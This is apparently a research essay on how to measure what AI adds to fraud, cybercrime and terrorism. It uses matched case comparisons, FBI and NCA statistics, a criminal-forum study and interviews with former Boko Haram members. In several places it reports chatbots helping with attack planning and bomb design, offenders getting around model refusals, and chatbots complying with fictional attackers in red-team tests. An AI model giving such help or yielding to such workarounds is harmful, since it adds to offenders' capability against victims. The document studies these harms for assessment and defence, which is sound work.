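Courts, police and banks have detailed records of how people committed fraud long before chatbots existed, so an analyst studying an AI-assisted fraud can often find a similar one by people who had no AI. Comparing the two shows which step AI changed and how earlier offenders completed that step. Similar cases are harder to find for an unusual intrusion or a bombing.

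### How to match two frauds

A matched comparison pairs an AI-involved fraud with an older one that followed the same script. The comparison is stronger when the two cases closely match in the kind of victim, the pretext and the sum demanded. The older case is evidence for the counterfactual baseline because it shows what offenders managed at each step without AI.

Ideally, the analyst chooses the older case for its script, before looking at how it ended. Fraud has a long history, so anyone who searches for an old success will find one. Suppose that a fraudulent email persuades one company in 1,000, and that adding a faked video call raises this to one in 100. If offenders try each method on 5,000 companies, the email alone succeeds 5 times and the email with the call succeeds 50 times. An analyst who compares one success from each group sees two companies that paid, and could wrongly conclude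 that the call made no difference. Two successes can show that offenders could complete the script without AI. To learn how much AI improved their chances, the analyst would also need the failures, which companies seldom publicize.

An older fraud can also be a poor comparison because working habits change. Video meetings with colleagues abroad became routine around 2020, so a faked one might have seemed odd to an employee in 2015. An AI-free fraud from the same year avoids this problem, but offenders who still work without AI may be less skilled than those who use it, or so skilled that they don't need it. An assessment should therefore use one comparison of each kind where possible.

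### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (roughly US$25.6 million). According to Hong Kong police, the fraud began with a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing. The offenders then held a video meeting in which the finance chief and the other participants were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud about a week later by asking head office.

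The Dutch branch of the French cinema company Pathé fell for nearly the same script in March 2018. The details became public because its finance director challenged his dismissal in court, and they include no sign of AI.

| Step | Arup, 2024 | Pathé, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a role | Finance chief at head office | Chief executive of the parent company |
| Pretext | Secret transaction | Secret purchase of a company in Dubai |
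| First contact | Message | Email |
| Overcoming doubt | Video meeting with deepfakes | More emails |
| Payment | 15 transfers, about US$25.6 million | Several transfers, more than €19 million |
| Discovery | Employee asked head office | Head office asked about the payments |

The deepfakes changed the fourth row. Pathé's directors also found the first request strange, but further emails were enough to reassure them, and the company lost almost as much as Arup did. Fraudsters have also long impersonated executives by voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a cloned voice to pose as a German chief executive and persuaded a subordinate in Britain to make an emergency payment. French fraudsters had been telephoning companies and imitating the boss's voice since the 2000s, using only their acting ability.

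Criminals had already faked video calls without AI. In 2015 and 2016, a group impersonated France's defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. On some video calls, a man wore a silicone mask of the minister and sat in an imitation of his office. Most of the people they approached refused, but the group still took tens of millions of euros. Faking a meeting full of familiar colleagues this way would have required several masks and actors, so deepfakes probably made that much cheaper.

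The faked figures on screen may have talked less than many summaries of the case suggest. Police said the offenders appeared to have prepared the fakes from public recordings, and that the figures mostly gave orders without conversing. Afterwards, the offenders kept in touch with the employee by other means. People still had to choose the target, invent the transaction and deal with questions as they arose.

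The comparison supports high confidence that this type of fraud was already feasible without AI. The employee was suspicious before the meeting and paid after it, which gives moderate confidence that the deepfakes increased the chance of success in this case. But the account of those suspicions presumably comes from the employee, who has an understandable reason to stress how convincing the call was. There is also no way to know whether a telephone call or another week of emails would have worked instead, as emails did at Pathé.

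Deceiving the victim is only part of a fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes two email frauds from the spring of 2025 without mentioning AI. In March, a home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire $1.3 million, and the FBI got the banks to freeze the receiving account. The account's owner was another fraud victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze allowed the city's bank to recall the money. Even if the offenders had used a perfect deepfake to deceive the city, the payment would have gone to the same frozen account.

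### AI in a romance scam

The Arup fraud depended on one meeting, whereas a romance scam can depend on thousands of messages. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) builds a crime script of these scams from 50 empirical studies. Most scams in those studies lasted several months, and the longest lasted eight years. The script has nine scenes, and offenders can skip some or return to earlier ones. For example, a scammer whose victim starts to ask about money may go back to courtship for a while.

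The first two columns of the table condense the script. The third is a judgment about where AI could plausibly help.

| Scene | What scammers do | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Join a group, learn from playbooks, create a persona | Photos, false documents |
| Target selection | Pick vulnerable people, contact many at once or buy lists of past victims | Sorting profiles |
| Initial contact | Write on dating apps, social media or email | Tailored first messages |
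| Move to a private channel | Leave the platform's monitoring behind | Little |
| Grooming | Build trust and isolate the victim | Conversation, translation, voices |
| Request for money | Ask for a small sum, then invent a crisis | Stories, supporting documents |
| Payment | Use transfers, gift cards or cryptocurrency | Little |
| Squeeze | Blackmail or threaten a victim who stops paying | Threatening messages, faked images |
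| Aftermath | Disappear, or return with an offer to recover the money | New personas |

Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan mention AI mainly in the first scene, where scammers increasingly use generated photos in their profiles. Scammers without AI use photos of models, strangers or earlier victims. Research in the review found that about half of scammers were in West Africa and that scammers typically posed as white Americans, so they already had ways to create false identities. A generated face may have some advantage, because a stolen photo has a real owner whom a suspicious victim may be able to find. But without evidence that victims shown stolen photos discovered the fraud more often, the use of a generated photo is probably incidental.

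The case that AI added something is stronger for translation. The UK National Crime Agency's *Online Harms*, part of its 2026 assessment of serious and organized crime, concludes that AI translation and better-quality scripts are widening the pool of potential victims and making fraud harder to recognize. Translation can allow a scammer who speaks no Danish to target Danish victims he could not otherwise reach. However, free machine translation, itself a form of AI, was available for years before ChatGPT, and chatbots mainly improve on its fluency. AI may make the fraud feasible when the comparison is with having no AI at all, since the scammer would then need a bilingual accomplice.

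AI's largest effect could be on grooming, because grooming takes so much labor. *Deceptive by Design*, a report by the Washington research organization C4ADS (2026), estimates that scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, already house hundreds of thousands of scammers. Many of the workers in such compounds are victims of trafficking. The FBI says that AI lets investment fraudsters quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. There is demand for such help. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that advertised Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams. That figure doesn't show how many users defrauded anyone.

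An example with invented numbers shows what such help could do. Suppose one worker can keep 30 conversations going at once, each lasts three months, and one target in 40 pays. The worker then gets through 120 conversations a year and defrauds three people. If AI drafts the replies and the worker can manage 90 conversations at once, the yearly total rises to nine. AI has tripled the number of people each worker defrauds, even though targets are no easier to persuade and courtship takes as long as before.

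Yet the number of victims may not rise. For example, a compound with 300 workers would defraud 900 people a year without AI. If its managers respond to AI by keeping only 100 workers, the compound still defrauds 900. Managers who can find more targets would probably keep everyone and expand. But if they are short of something else, such as accounts to receive the money, AI mostly saves them wages, which are already low when the workers are captives.

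A script drawn from victims' reports could easily miss this use of AI, because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note that none of the ten earlier models of romance scams they compared drew directly on offenders. AI's small part in their script is therefore weak evidence that scammers seldom use it. It is also hard to learn from case files how well a chatbot can carry out such a conversation, so the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested models on fraud.

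Anthropic's September 2026 report lists a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users among its notable cases. Ordinary romance scammers look for victims on someone else's platform and then lure them away from its moderators. Owning the app changes this script considerably. Victims come to the offender, who is also the moderator, so target selection, first contact and the move to a private channel largely merge. More of the work falls in the preparation scene, where someone has to build the apps, fill them with believable profiles and attract users.

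Coding help would therefore matter most to operators who couldn't build the software themselves or pay someone to do it. Fake apps are not new. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan cite a 2023 study of scammers who took payments through an app they had developed. If the operators made one poor app before they had AI and a dozen good ones afterwards, AI probably increased their scale. If chatbots also posed as the users' matches, the grooming scene would need a separate comparison of conversations per operator.

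### A study of 167 cases

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) looks for patterns across 167 documented cases of AI and deepfake fraud worldwide from 2019 to 2025, instead of comparing pairs of cases. It examines when the frauds happened, who the victims were, how much they lost and how countries differed. Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available. Victims were increasingly individuals rather than companies. Companies suffered most of the losses at first, but individuals later accounted for more of them.

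A fraud can enter a collection like this only if someone documented it and recognized the AI, which is much more likely for a deepfake of a celebrity than for a letter that a chatbot polished. This also makes the sample very small. The 167 cases average about 24 a year, while in 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints with some reference to AI. The collection is useful for seeing what kinds of AI fraud exist, but a rise in the number of cases could come from more fraud, more journalists looking for it, or more victims who have heard of deepfakes.

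Coding the cases is hard. Dao Insights' *Deepfake fraud in China* reports that 47,000 people spent money after seeing a deepfake of the diver Quan Hongchan promoting eggs. A researcher could count this as one incident or as 47,000 victims, and the choice would greatly affect any comparison between companies and individuals. Accounts of even famous cases differ. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes the victim of the Hong Kong fraud as a bank manager, while Dao Insights describes an employee obeying a deepfake of her boss. Coding from the first account would put the victim in the wrong occupation, and perhaps in the wrong industry.

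Like Broekaert and Webber's database of terrorist plots, the collection includes only cases involving AI, so its loss figures can't show what AI added. The shift toward individual victims can't show this either. If fraudsters in general were turning to individuals, perhaps because social media advertising made individuals easier to reach, fraudsters using AI would show the same shift.

A comparison group would help show what AI added. For each of the 167 cases, a researcher could look for a fraud that used the same script in the same country and year, but without AI. If only the AI group had moved toward targeting individuals, AI would be a more likely explanation for the shift. Larger losses in the AI group would also be some evidence of AI's effect, although more ambitious offenders might be more likely to adopt AI. *Examining the Role of Deepfake Technology in Organized Fraud* (Lin, 2025)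 compares three deepfake cases with one another, which shows how such frauds differ but not what the deepfakes contributed.

The 167-case study claims that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI fraud, and it cites China as an example. This may be true, but a low number of documented cases could also mean that fewer became public, and Dao Insights calls deepfake fraud in China a growing problem. A researcher could check whether frauds without AI fell at the same time. If they did, a general crackdown on fraud would explain the decline just as well as AI rules would.

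### What the official totals add

Official totals cover far more fraud than any collection of cases. In 2025, the FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. Complaints with a reference to AI made up 2.2 percent of the total and accounted for $893 million, or 4.3 percent, of the losses.

Those percentages do not measure how much fraud involved AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about an investment in a nonexistent AI trading program could therefore qualify even if the swindler did not use AI. The label may well miss more cases than it wrongly includes, because many victims, according to the FBI, don't realize how far AI may be involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper on tracking AI harms, concludes that no one can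 tell how many of the known complaints involved deepfake investment scams.

The FBI's figures allow a rough comparison within each type of fraud. The averages below are reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of that type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
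| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |

The second row includes only 135 AI-related complaints of email fraud, with total losses of $30 million, so a single fraud the size of Arup's would account for most of the money. Companies that lose a large sum may also investigate more thoroughly and be more likely to find AI. For both reasons, the row doesn't prove that AI nearly doubles the takings from email fraud. In romance scams, the AI-related complaints had the smaller average loss. This could mean that AI leads scammers to poorer victims, that victims who notice AI stop paying sooner, or that the AI label is unreliable.

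Trends are also hard to interpret. From 2023 to 2025, reported losses rose 89 percent for investment fraud and 42 percent for romance scams, but only 3 percent for business email compromise. Chatbots are especially good at writing plausible business emails, so these figures fit poorly with the idea that AI is driving up all fraud. The FBI had no AI label in the earlier years, so nobody can use its complaints to tell whether AI-related fraud grew faster than other fraud.

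Even if none of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses in 2025 would have happened without AI, and there had been no such losses the year before, they would account for only 30 percent of that year's $2.1 billion increase in investment fraud. The true share could be higher if AI played an undetected part in many other complaints, or close to zero if most of the swindlers would have succeeded without it.

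In Britain, the National Crime Agency found "no evidence of a substantial change in the overall threat" from fraud in 2025. Monthly reports peaked in July and October, then fell back to about the level at the start of the year. In the same assessment, the agency describes AI translation, tailored emails and false identity documents as helping offenders. Both findings can be true because AI can affect fraud without changing the total. If better bank controls would have cut 100,000 frauds to 80,000, and AI enabled another 20,000, the total would stay the same, but AI would have raised fraud by a quarter over the 80,000 expected without it. Different types of fraud can also offset one another. The agency reports growth in investment fraud and in the use of stolen card details online, despite the stable overall level. AI can also change how fraud is carried out without adding victims, for example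 if a scam compound uses it to replace two thirds of its workers.

A rising total is just as ambiguous. Cases of online fraud with stolen card details rose 22 percent in the first half of 2025, from 1.36 million to 1.66 million. The National Crime Agency connects this with criminals buying stolen data on online marketplaces, which they can do without AI. The agency also suggests that online advertising is a likely factor in rising investment losses. Cryptocurrency, new scam compounds and greater willingness to report fraud can also raise totals. AI may help with some of these, such as writing the advertisements, but the total alone does not show how much of the rise is due to AI.

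Attempts at AI-assisted fraud may be growing faster than successes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites security industry figures showing that deepfake fraud attempts at contact centers rose 1,300 percent, or fourteenfold, from 2024 to 2025. The FBI's figure for investment fraud losses grew by about a third over the same period. The two figures cover different crimes, and contact centers may have become better at spotting deepfakes. Still, it is reasonable to infer, as the paper does, that exposure to deepfake investment fraud is growing at least as fast as the number of successful attacks. If so, AI's effect on the number of attempts is clearer than its effect on the chance that each one works.

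Comparing matched countries could also make fraud totals more informative. If AI translation has a large effect, fraud by foreign groups should have risen more since 2022 in countries with small languages, such as Finland, than in English-speaking countries, where scammers already had plenty of people who could write in the victims' language. A researcher would have to allow for differences in banking and reporting, but rising cryptocurrency prices or a new kind of investment scam would affect both groups of countries. A larger increase in the small-language countries would therefore be better evidence of an AI effect than a rise everywhere.

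Police could also collect better data as they investigate. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) proposes a taskforce within the National Crime Agency to gather information from British police forces and log how criminal groups use AI. The log would be far more useful if investigators also recorded how those groups worked before they adopted AI, and kept equally detailed records of fraudsters who never used it.

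## What offenders say in criminal forums and interviews

Case files and fraud statistics tend to leave out how offenders worked before they had AI. Offenders know this history, and some discuss it with one another in online forums or with researchers after leaving a group. They can describe the tools they already had, the attempts that failed, and why they took up AI or dropped it.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a 2024 forum post by a user who needed a small program to fetch email and list the subject lines. (This is Ben Collier, not the political scientist who described the process-tracing tests.) The user spent an hour searching the web and tried ten programs without success. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Because the post records what the user tried without AI and how long it took, it is good evidence that AI saved effort.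 It doesn't show that AI made the task possible, because the user might have found a working program by searching longer. The task was also innocent, like most of the coding successes that forum members report.

Offenders' accounts can overstate or understate how much AI helped them. Someone selling an AI tool has reason to exaggerate what it does, while someone with a profitable method may keep quiet about it. A former fighter may credit AI with his own work because that sounds less incriminating, or may tell an interviewer who asks about AI what she seems to want to hear. Honest people also misjudge how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more productive but took 19 percent longer when using them.

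A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. After taking one much-publicized criminal chatbot off the market, its apparent developers said that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere. Sellers rarely say this about their product, but these developers were also complaining about press coverage, which gave them a reason to seem harmless, so their admission should still be discounted somewhat.

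### The CrimeBB study

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of criminal forums and chat channels. Some forums cover hacking in general, and others specialize in subjects such as stolen accounts, video game cheating or romance scams.

The researchers searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. They kept whole threads so replies stayed with the posts they answered. The search found 808,526 threads, many of them irrelevant because the terms included common words such as "model". The researchers then removed threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 10, 2025.

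There were too many of these to read closely, so the researchers drew three samples. They took 300 threads at random across forums and dates, then another 300 from across the topics that software had sorted the collection into. They also used a language model, run on their own computers, to pick out 2,603 more that seemed to be about vibe coding. Two researchers read the combined sample and grouped what they found into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

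The language model had labeled 106 threads as cases where AI helped someone overcome a barrier. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the model's specific labels were almost always wrong, and they didn't use them. Vibe coding also appeared far more often in the threads the model picked than in the random sample. The study therefore has no figure for how many offenders benefited from AI. Its main findings are two experienced readers' judgments of what was common, rare or missing.

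### Ready-made tools and existing skills

The readers concluded that AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. Beginners gained little, partly because they could get better tools elsewhere than they could build with a chatbot. Since the 2000s, much of cybercrime has become a service industry, in which offenders copy or buy scripts and website templates, rent working tools, or pay someone else to run the technical part.

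Beginners also struggled to use what AI gave them. Forum members said that a user needs to know what to ask for and recognize mistakes in the result. One warned that people without basic programming knowledge would not know which part of the code had broken, or even how to ask the chatbot to fix it. When another member posted a method for disguising malicious software with AI, a more experienced one replied that a security analyst could deal with such work in an hour.

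Criminal chatbots had less effect than their publicity suggested. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" models, supposedly free of the usual restrictions, on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access and speculated about the future, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these models to learn or to make working tools. An earlier analysis of 160 forum threads by Benoît Dupont and two co-authors, which the researchers cite, also found little successful use of custom-made criminal models. Forum members were mostly interested in mainstream products.

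Forum members had several reasons for limiting their use of AI or giving it up. Ways around mainstream models' refusals became harder to find after late 2024 and usually worked for a week at most. Models they could run on their own machines were slower and less capable. One programmer advised against AI because relying on it for routine code had quickly weakened his own skills. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot was a poor substitute for that company. Testing a model's capabilities would not reveal this last reason.

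Forum members' use of AI changed in 2026, though less than one might expect. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. From January onwards, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for vibe coding, as ordinary software companies were doing, mostly for general programming connected with their schemes. As before, skilled users got the most from it and beginners complained.

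Many forum members announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. If writing software had been the main obstacle, finishing the program should have brought in some income, so they evidently lacked something else, such as customers or a workable scheme. AI coding had also become so common that it no longer gave much advantage over competitors.

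AI might increase crime even if the new offenders never use it. Forum members worried about losing legitimate programming work, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime. They think this may be the most important effect, but a crime script would not show it because these offenders need not use AI at any step.

### Automation and fraud

Offenders had more success with AI in schemes that were already highly automated and earned very little per attempt. Some filled websites with text to attract visitors from search engines and collect advertising money. Their income fell when people began asking chatbots instead of searching, and when Google put AI summaries at the top of its results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Even these schemes took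 a lot of manual copying, editing and checking.

In romance scams and paid sexual chats under false identities, some forum members used AI to handle more conversations at once, while others used it to put more effort into fewer people, hoping to raise the chance of success. One seller, who claimed the method works, described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally making a live deepfake video call when a customer wanted proof. In another thread, about AI-generated influencers, a member predicted that if 5,000 people copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

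The forums contain almost no firsthand accounts of deepfake fraud against companies, such as the Arup case. Members mostly discussed news reports about it. Professional groups may be committing these frauds without discussing them in public, so the lack of firsthand accounts is weak evidence about how well such frauds work.

As early as 2023, one service sold AI-generated fake nudes for $1 each, so customers didn't need to know how to use an image generator or edit photographs. The existence of a market suggests that making such pictures still took some skill or effort. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking prices to see whether safeguards work, since a rising price would be a sign that they do.

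The researchers found no market for AI services that would run the rest of a criminal business, for example by managing networks of hijacked computers or turning stolen money into cash.

### Where growth stops

Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two imagined futures. They call the more extreme one the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, one person can buy a package of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal gang, and the whole trade reorganizes around such packages. In the milder future, "Vibercrime", offenders use AI for programming and routine administration, and more beginners join in, but the trade otherwise changes little.

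The forums of mid-2026 looked more like Vibercrime, except that AI had not noticeably lowered the skill barrier for beginners. The large networks of automated accounts that some members ran showed traces of the other future. A few members had begun using theirs to influence which companies chatbots recommend.

To explain why new criminal methods so often fail to spread, the researchers use a six-stage model that Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2021. It describes cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship and follows a method from its first use until it stops growing. The last column of the table shows where the forum evidence fits in the model.

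| Stage | What it covers | AI in the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before anyone can start | Chatbots are widely available |
| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources a newcomer needs | Little change for beginners |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond early experiments | Mass production of text, images and conversations |
| Bottlenecks | Whatever holds back growth | Managing many accounts; checking AI's output |
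| Weak defenses | Whether defenders are absent or struggling | AI disguises automated activity, but safeguards add cost |
| Saturation | Hard limits, such as competition for victims | More content, warier victims, lower returns |

The model describes a whole line of business and a crime script describes a single crime, but the two are compatible. Barriers to entry concern feasibility. Pathways and bottlenecks mostly affect scale, and defenders affect both scale and success. Saturation is harder to see in one offender's case because it depends on what all the other offenders are doing.

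Suppose 100 operators of junk websites share $1 million a year in advertising, in proportion to how many pages each has. With 1,000 pages each, they earn $10,000 each. If all of them use AI to double their pages, they still earn $10,000 each. But if one operator then gave up AI, he would have 1,000 of the 199,000 pages and earn only about $5,000. An analyst studying a single operator would find that AI about doubled that operator's income, even though it added nothing to what the 100 operators earn together.

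Much of the case against a large AI effect rests on what forum members did not discuss. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would be selling tools or tutorials based on it, as happened with earlier methods. This is reasonable, because sellers in these forums advertise everything else, but it applies only to offenders who use open forums. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or the larger criminal organizations. They found no credible account of anyone using AI to find new software flaws, yet Anthropic's logs from the spring of 2026 show a hacktivist using Claude to develop an exploit for such a flaw. The forums are therefore better evidence about ordinary offenders than about exceptional ones, and they can't rule out providers' claims that AI sometimes replaces skill.

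The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* quotes Ben Collier's advice to industry, "don't panic yet". He sees a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems that criminals could attack with little skill. He may be right, but his view isn't based on the forum posts, where the researchers saw little practical discussion of such attacks beyond some talk of badly made websites.

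### Former members of Boko Haram

A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, based on interviews in Nigeria, reached a more alarming conclusion about how the jihadist movement Boko Haram uses AI. Boko Haram's insurgency has killed about 43,000 people. The study covers both of its rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

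The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and she told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that people opened up only after a lot of trust-building. That probably got her franker answers than a stranger would have heard. But the 27 interviewees are people one researcher could reach and persuade to talk, so they aren't a random sample of either faction. They gave about two interviews each, so there are at most 27 independent witnesses.

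Reports differ on when she interviewed them. France 24 dates the latest interviews to mid-2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The difference matters because someone interviewed in 2026 was recalling events at least a year old.

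Former members said the factions used ordinary commercial chatbots, which is what CSIS expects of terrorist groups in general. They described using the chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders and supplied laptops and accounts. Reportedly, 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session.

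Both factions set up dedicated AI teams, of five to 20 people according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots and had to pass their questions to a commander or the team. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the groups had "really institutionalised" AI, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The teams are more persuasive evidence than the fighters' enthusiasm, because a group at war has to take people and equipment from other work to set them up. They show that the leaders thought AI was worth those resources, although leaders can be wrong about that.

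A commander who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film asked a chatbot how his men could jump the trenches that protected military bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter told Juelich that AI was valuable because "trial and error can kill you", but this group lost more than two thirds of those 26 men to trial and error even with AI's advice. The idea came from the film, mechanics prepared the motorcycles, and the main obstacle was learning to ride the jump. AI may have made the attempt more likely to succeed, but an experienced rider might have helped at least as much.

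One man recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Commanders might have learned this from the 60 deaths alone. To judge what AI added, we would need to know whether they had lost men in the same way before and kept sending large forces.

The claim about explosives is closer to a before-and-after comparison. A former member said the group's bombs were weaker before it got design advice from AI. If that is accurate, AI increased the harm from each successful attack. But Islamic State operatives were visiting the camps in the same years, and Juelich says AI knowledge traveled along routes that had long carried weapons and drone skills. The visitors may have improved the bombs themselves, or could have done so if there had been no chatbot. An interviewee who remembers the laptops and the bigger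 explosions arriving together can't easily tell whether AI or the visitors made the difference.

### What supports the interviews

Matching descriptions of the training and AI teams from several people are better evidence than one person's story, especially when those people come from rival factions. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner much the same about her research. This agreement is good evidence that the factions used AI in their operations, but weaker evidence for any particular story, since neither researcher confirmed that a chatbot had improved a specific bomb or attack.

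Access to the chatbots was strictly limited and few members used them, so some interviewees were probably repeating what they had heard. Several quotations describe what "they" asked or studied, though one former member said "we used it a lot". The AI specialists' accounts of their own chats should count for more than a fighter's account of what the specialists told his commander.

In *the handler was the app*, former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram makes the main criticism of the study, that it is field testimony with no server logs or forensic evidence and no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal. HSToday likewise reports that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

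A passage that ASIS International quotes from the study seems to go further. It says combined improvements in areas such as recruitment, intelligence and planning enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares several improvements with one, rather than comparing what the group could do with and without AI.

We can therefore have fairly high confidence that both factions used AI for more than propaganda, and moderate confidence that it saved them time and gave them some useful advice. Our confidence that it made their attacks deadlier should be low until someone corroborates the recollections with physical evidence or chat records.

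### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that offenders prefer mainstream chatbots to specialized criminal ones and, at least by 2026, use them heavily. Neither shows that AI made a previously impossible crime possible. Juelich asked whether and how an armed group had adopted AI, and the answer was striking because most experts had expected little beyond propaganda. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed the economics of cybercrime, which is a much harder test to pass because offenders in every criminal forum could use AI daily without changing the business.

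Differences between the groups explain some of the remaining gap. Forum members mostly work alone or in small ventures and compete with one another, so a beginner had to write the prompts and judge the answers himself. Boko Haram could choose its most capable people, train them and have them answer questions for everyone else. A fighter with no technical skill could therefore benefit from AI without learning to use it.

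The alternatives to AI also differed. Cybercriminals can buy or copy ready-made tools for most common tasks, but a commander facing a trench or an unfamiliar captured weapon has an unusual problem that probably no one nearby has solved. A chatbot that will discuss any problem is more useful to him than to them, even if its advice is mediocre. His best alternative was probably the network of foreign jihadists, who were not always in the camp.

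Better models can't explain why the Nigerian accounts are more dramatic, because the interviewees' experience ended in 2024 and the forum data run to July 2026. The difference in dates may explain why the two sources disagree about safeguards. Former Boko Haram members called the restrictions manageable, and forum members also had some success getting around them until late 2024, when they began to complain. According to ASIS International, AI companies say that their safeguards have improved significantly since then. Boko Haram's outside trainers and multiple accounts would also have helped it keep going after a refusal, so safeguards that frustrate a lone forum member may not stop an organization.

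Boasting and secrecy probably also help explain why the two studies differ. Forum members who profit from AI have a reason to hide it from competitors, which would make the forum study understate AI's effect. Former fighters no longer have that reason and were talking to a specialist in technology and terrorism, so their accounts may give AI a larger role than it had in the camps. The researchers' own expectations may also have influenced their findings. Hughes and colleagues are openly skeptical of AI hype and say that their results depend heavily on how they interpreted the posts, while Juelich calls AI misuse by terrorists "a present and growing reality".

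Chat records could settle some of this. Former members said that the AI teams had paid subscriptions on several platforms, so the companies may still hold logs of the teams' questions and the chatbots' answers. Hersman has proposed a center where governments and AI companies could combine such records with intelligence and with interviews like Juelich's. For the bombs, investigators could check whether the advice came before the group changed its design, and whether the group was already using the new design when the first trainer arrived.

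## Tests of the help AI models give at each step

Investigators often can't get an offender's chat records, but evaluators can produce their own through red-team tests. They pose as offenders, ask a model for help with a crime and grade its answers. They can also send the same requests to many models, which isn't possible with case files. Because they never commit the crime, they have to infer how much the answers would have helped a real offender.

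### From a crime script to graded answers

Evaluators start with a crime script and write prompts for each step. For a burglary, they might ask how to choose a house, how to tell whether anyone is home and where to sell the stolen goods. Separate prompts reveal more than a single request for help with the whole crime, because a model may refuse at one step and help at another. An expert or a second model then grades each answer against a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each score.

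A test can measure uplift only if it compares a model's answers with a baseline, such as what a person could find with a search engine. Many tests instead measure compliance, or how often a model helps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked ten leading chatbots questions from fictional would-be attackers. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

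Compliance figures are useful to a regulator, but a chatbot counts as complying even if it only gives a building's opening hours or instructions that don't work. Help adds to an offender's capability, an effect called uplift, only if it is accurate enough to use and better, faster or cheaper than what the offender could have got elsewhere. Invented figures for two chatbots show how much compliance and uplift can differ.

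| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Answers given | 90 | 30 |
| Answers accurate enough to use | 60 | 28 |
| Usable answers better than the offender's alternatives | 5 | 15 |

A compliance test would rate model A three times as dangerous as model B, while an uplift test would give the reverse ratio. A weak model without safeguards might resemble A, and a very capable model that usually refuses might resemble B.

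### The AI Security Institute's fraud test

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute tried to build the baseline into the grades. Police and policy experts checked their stages, prompts and rubrics for realism.

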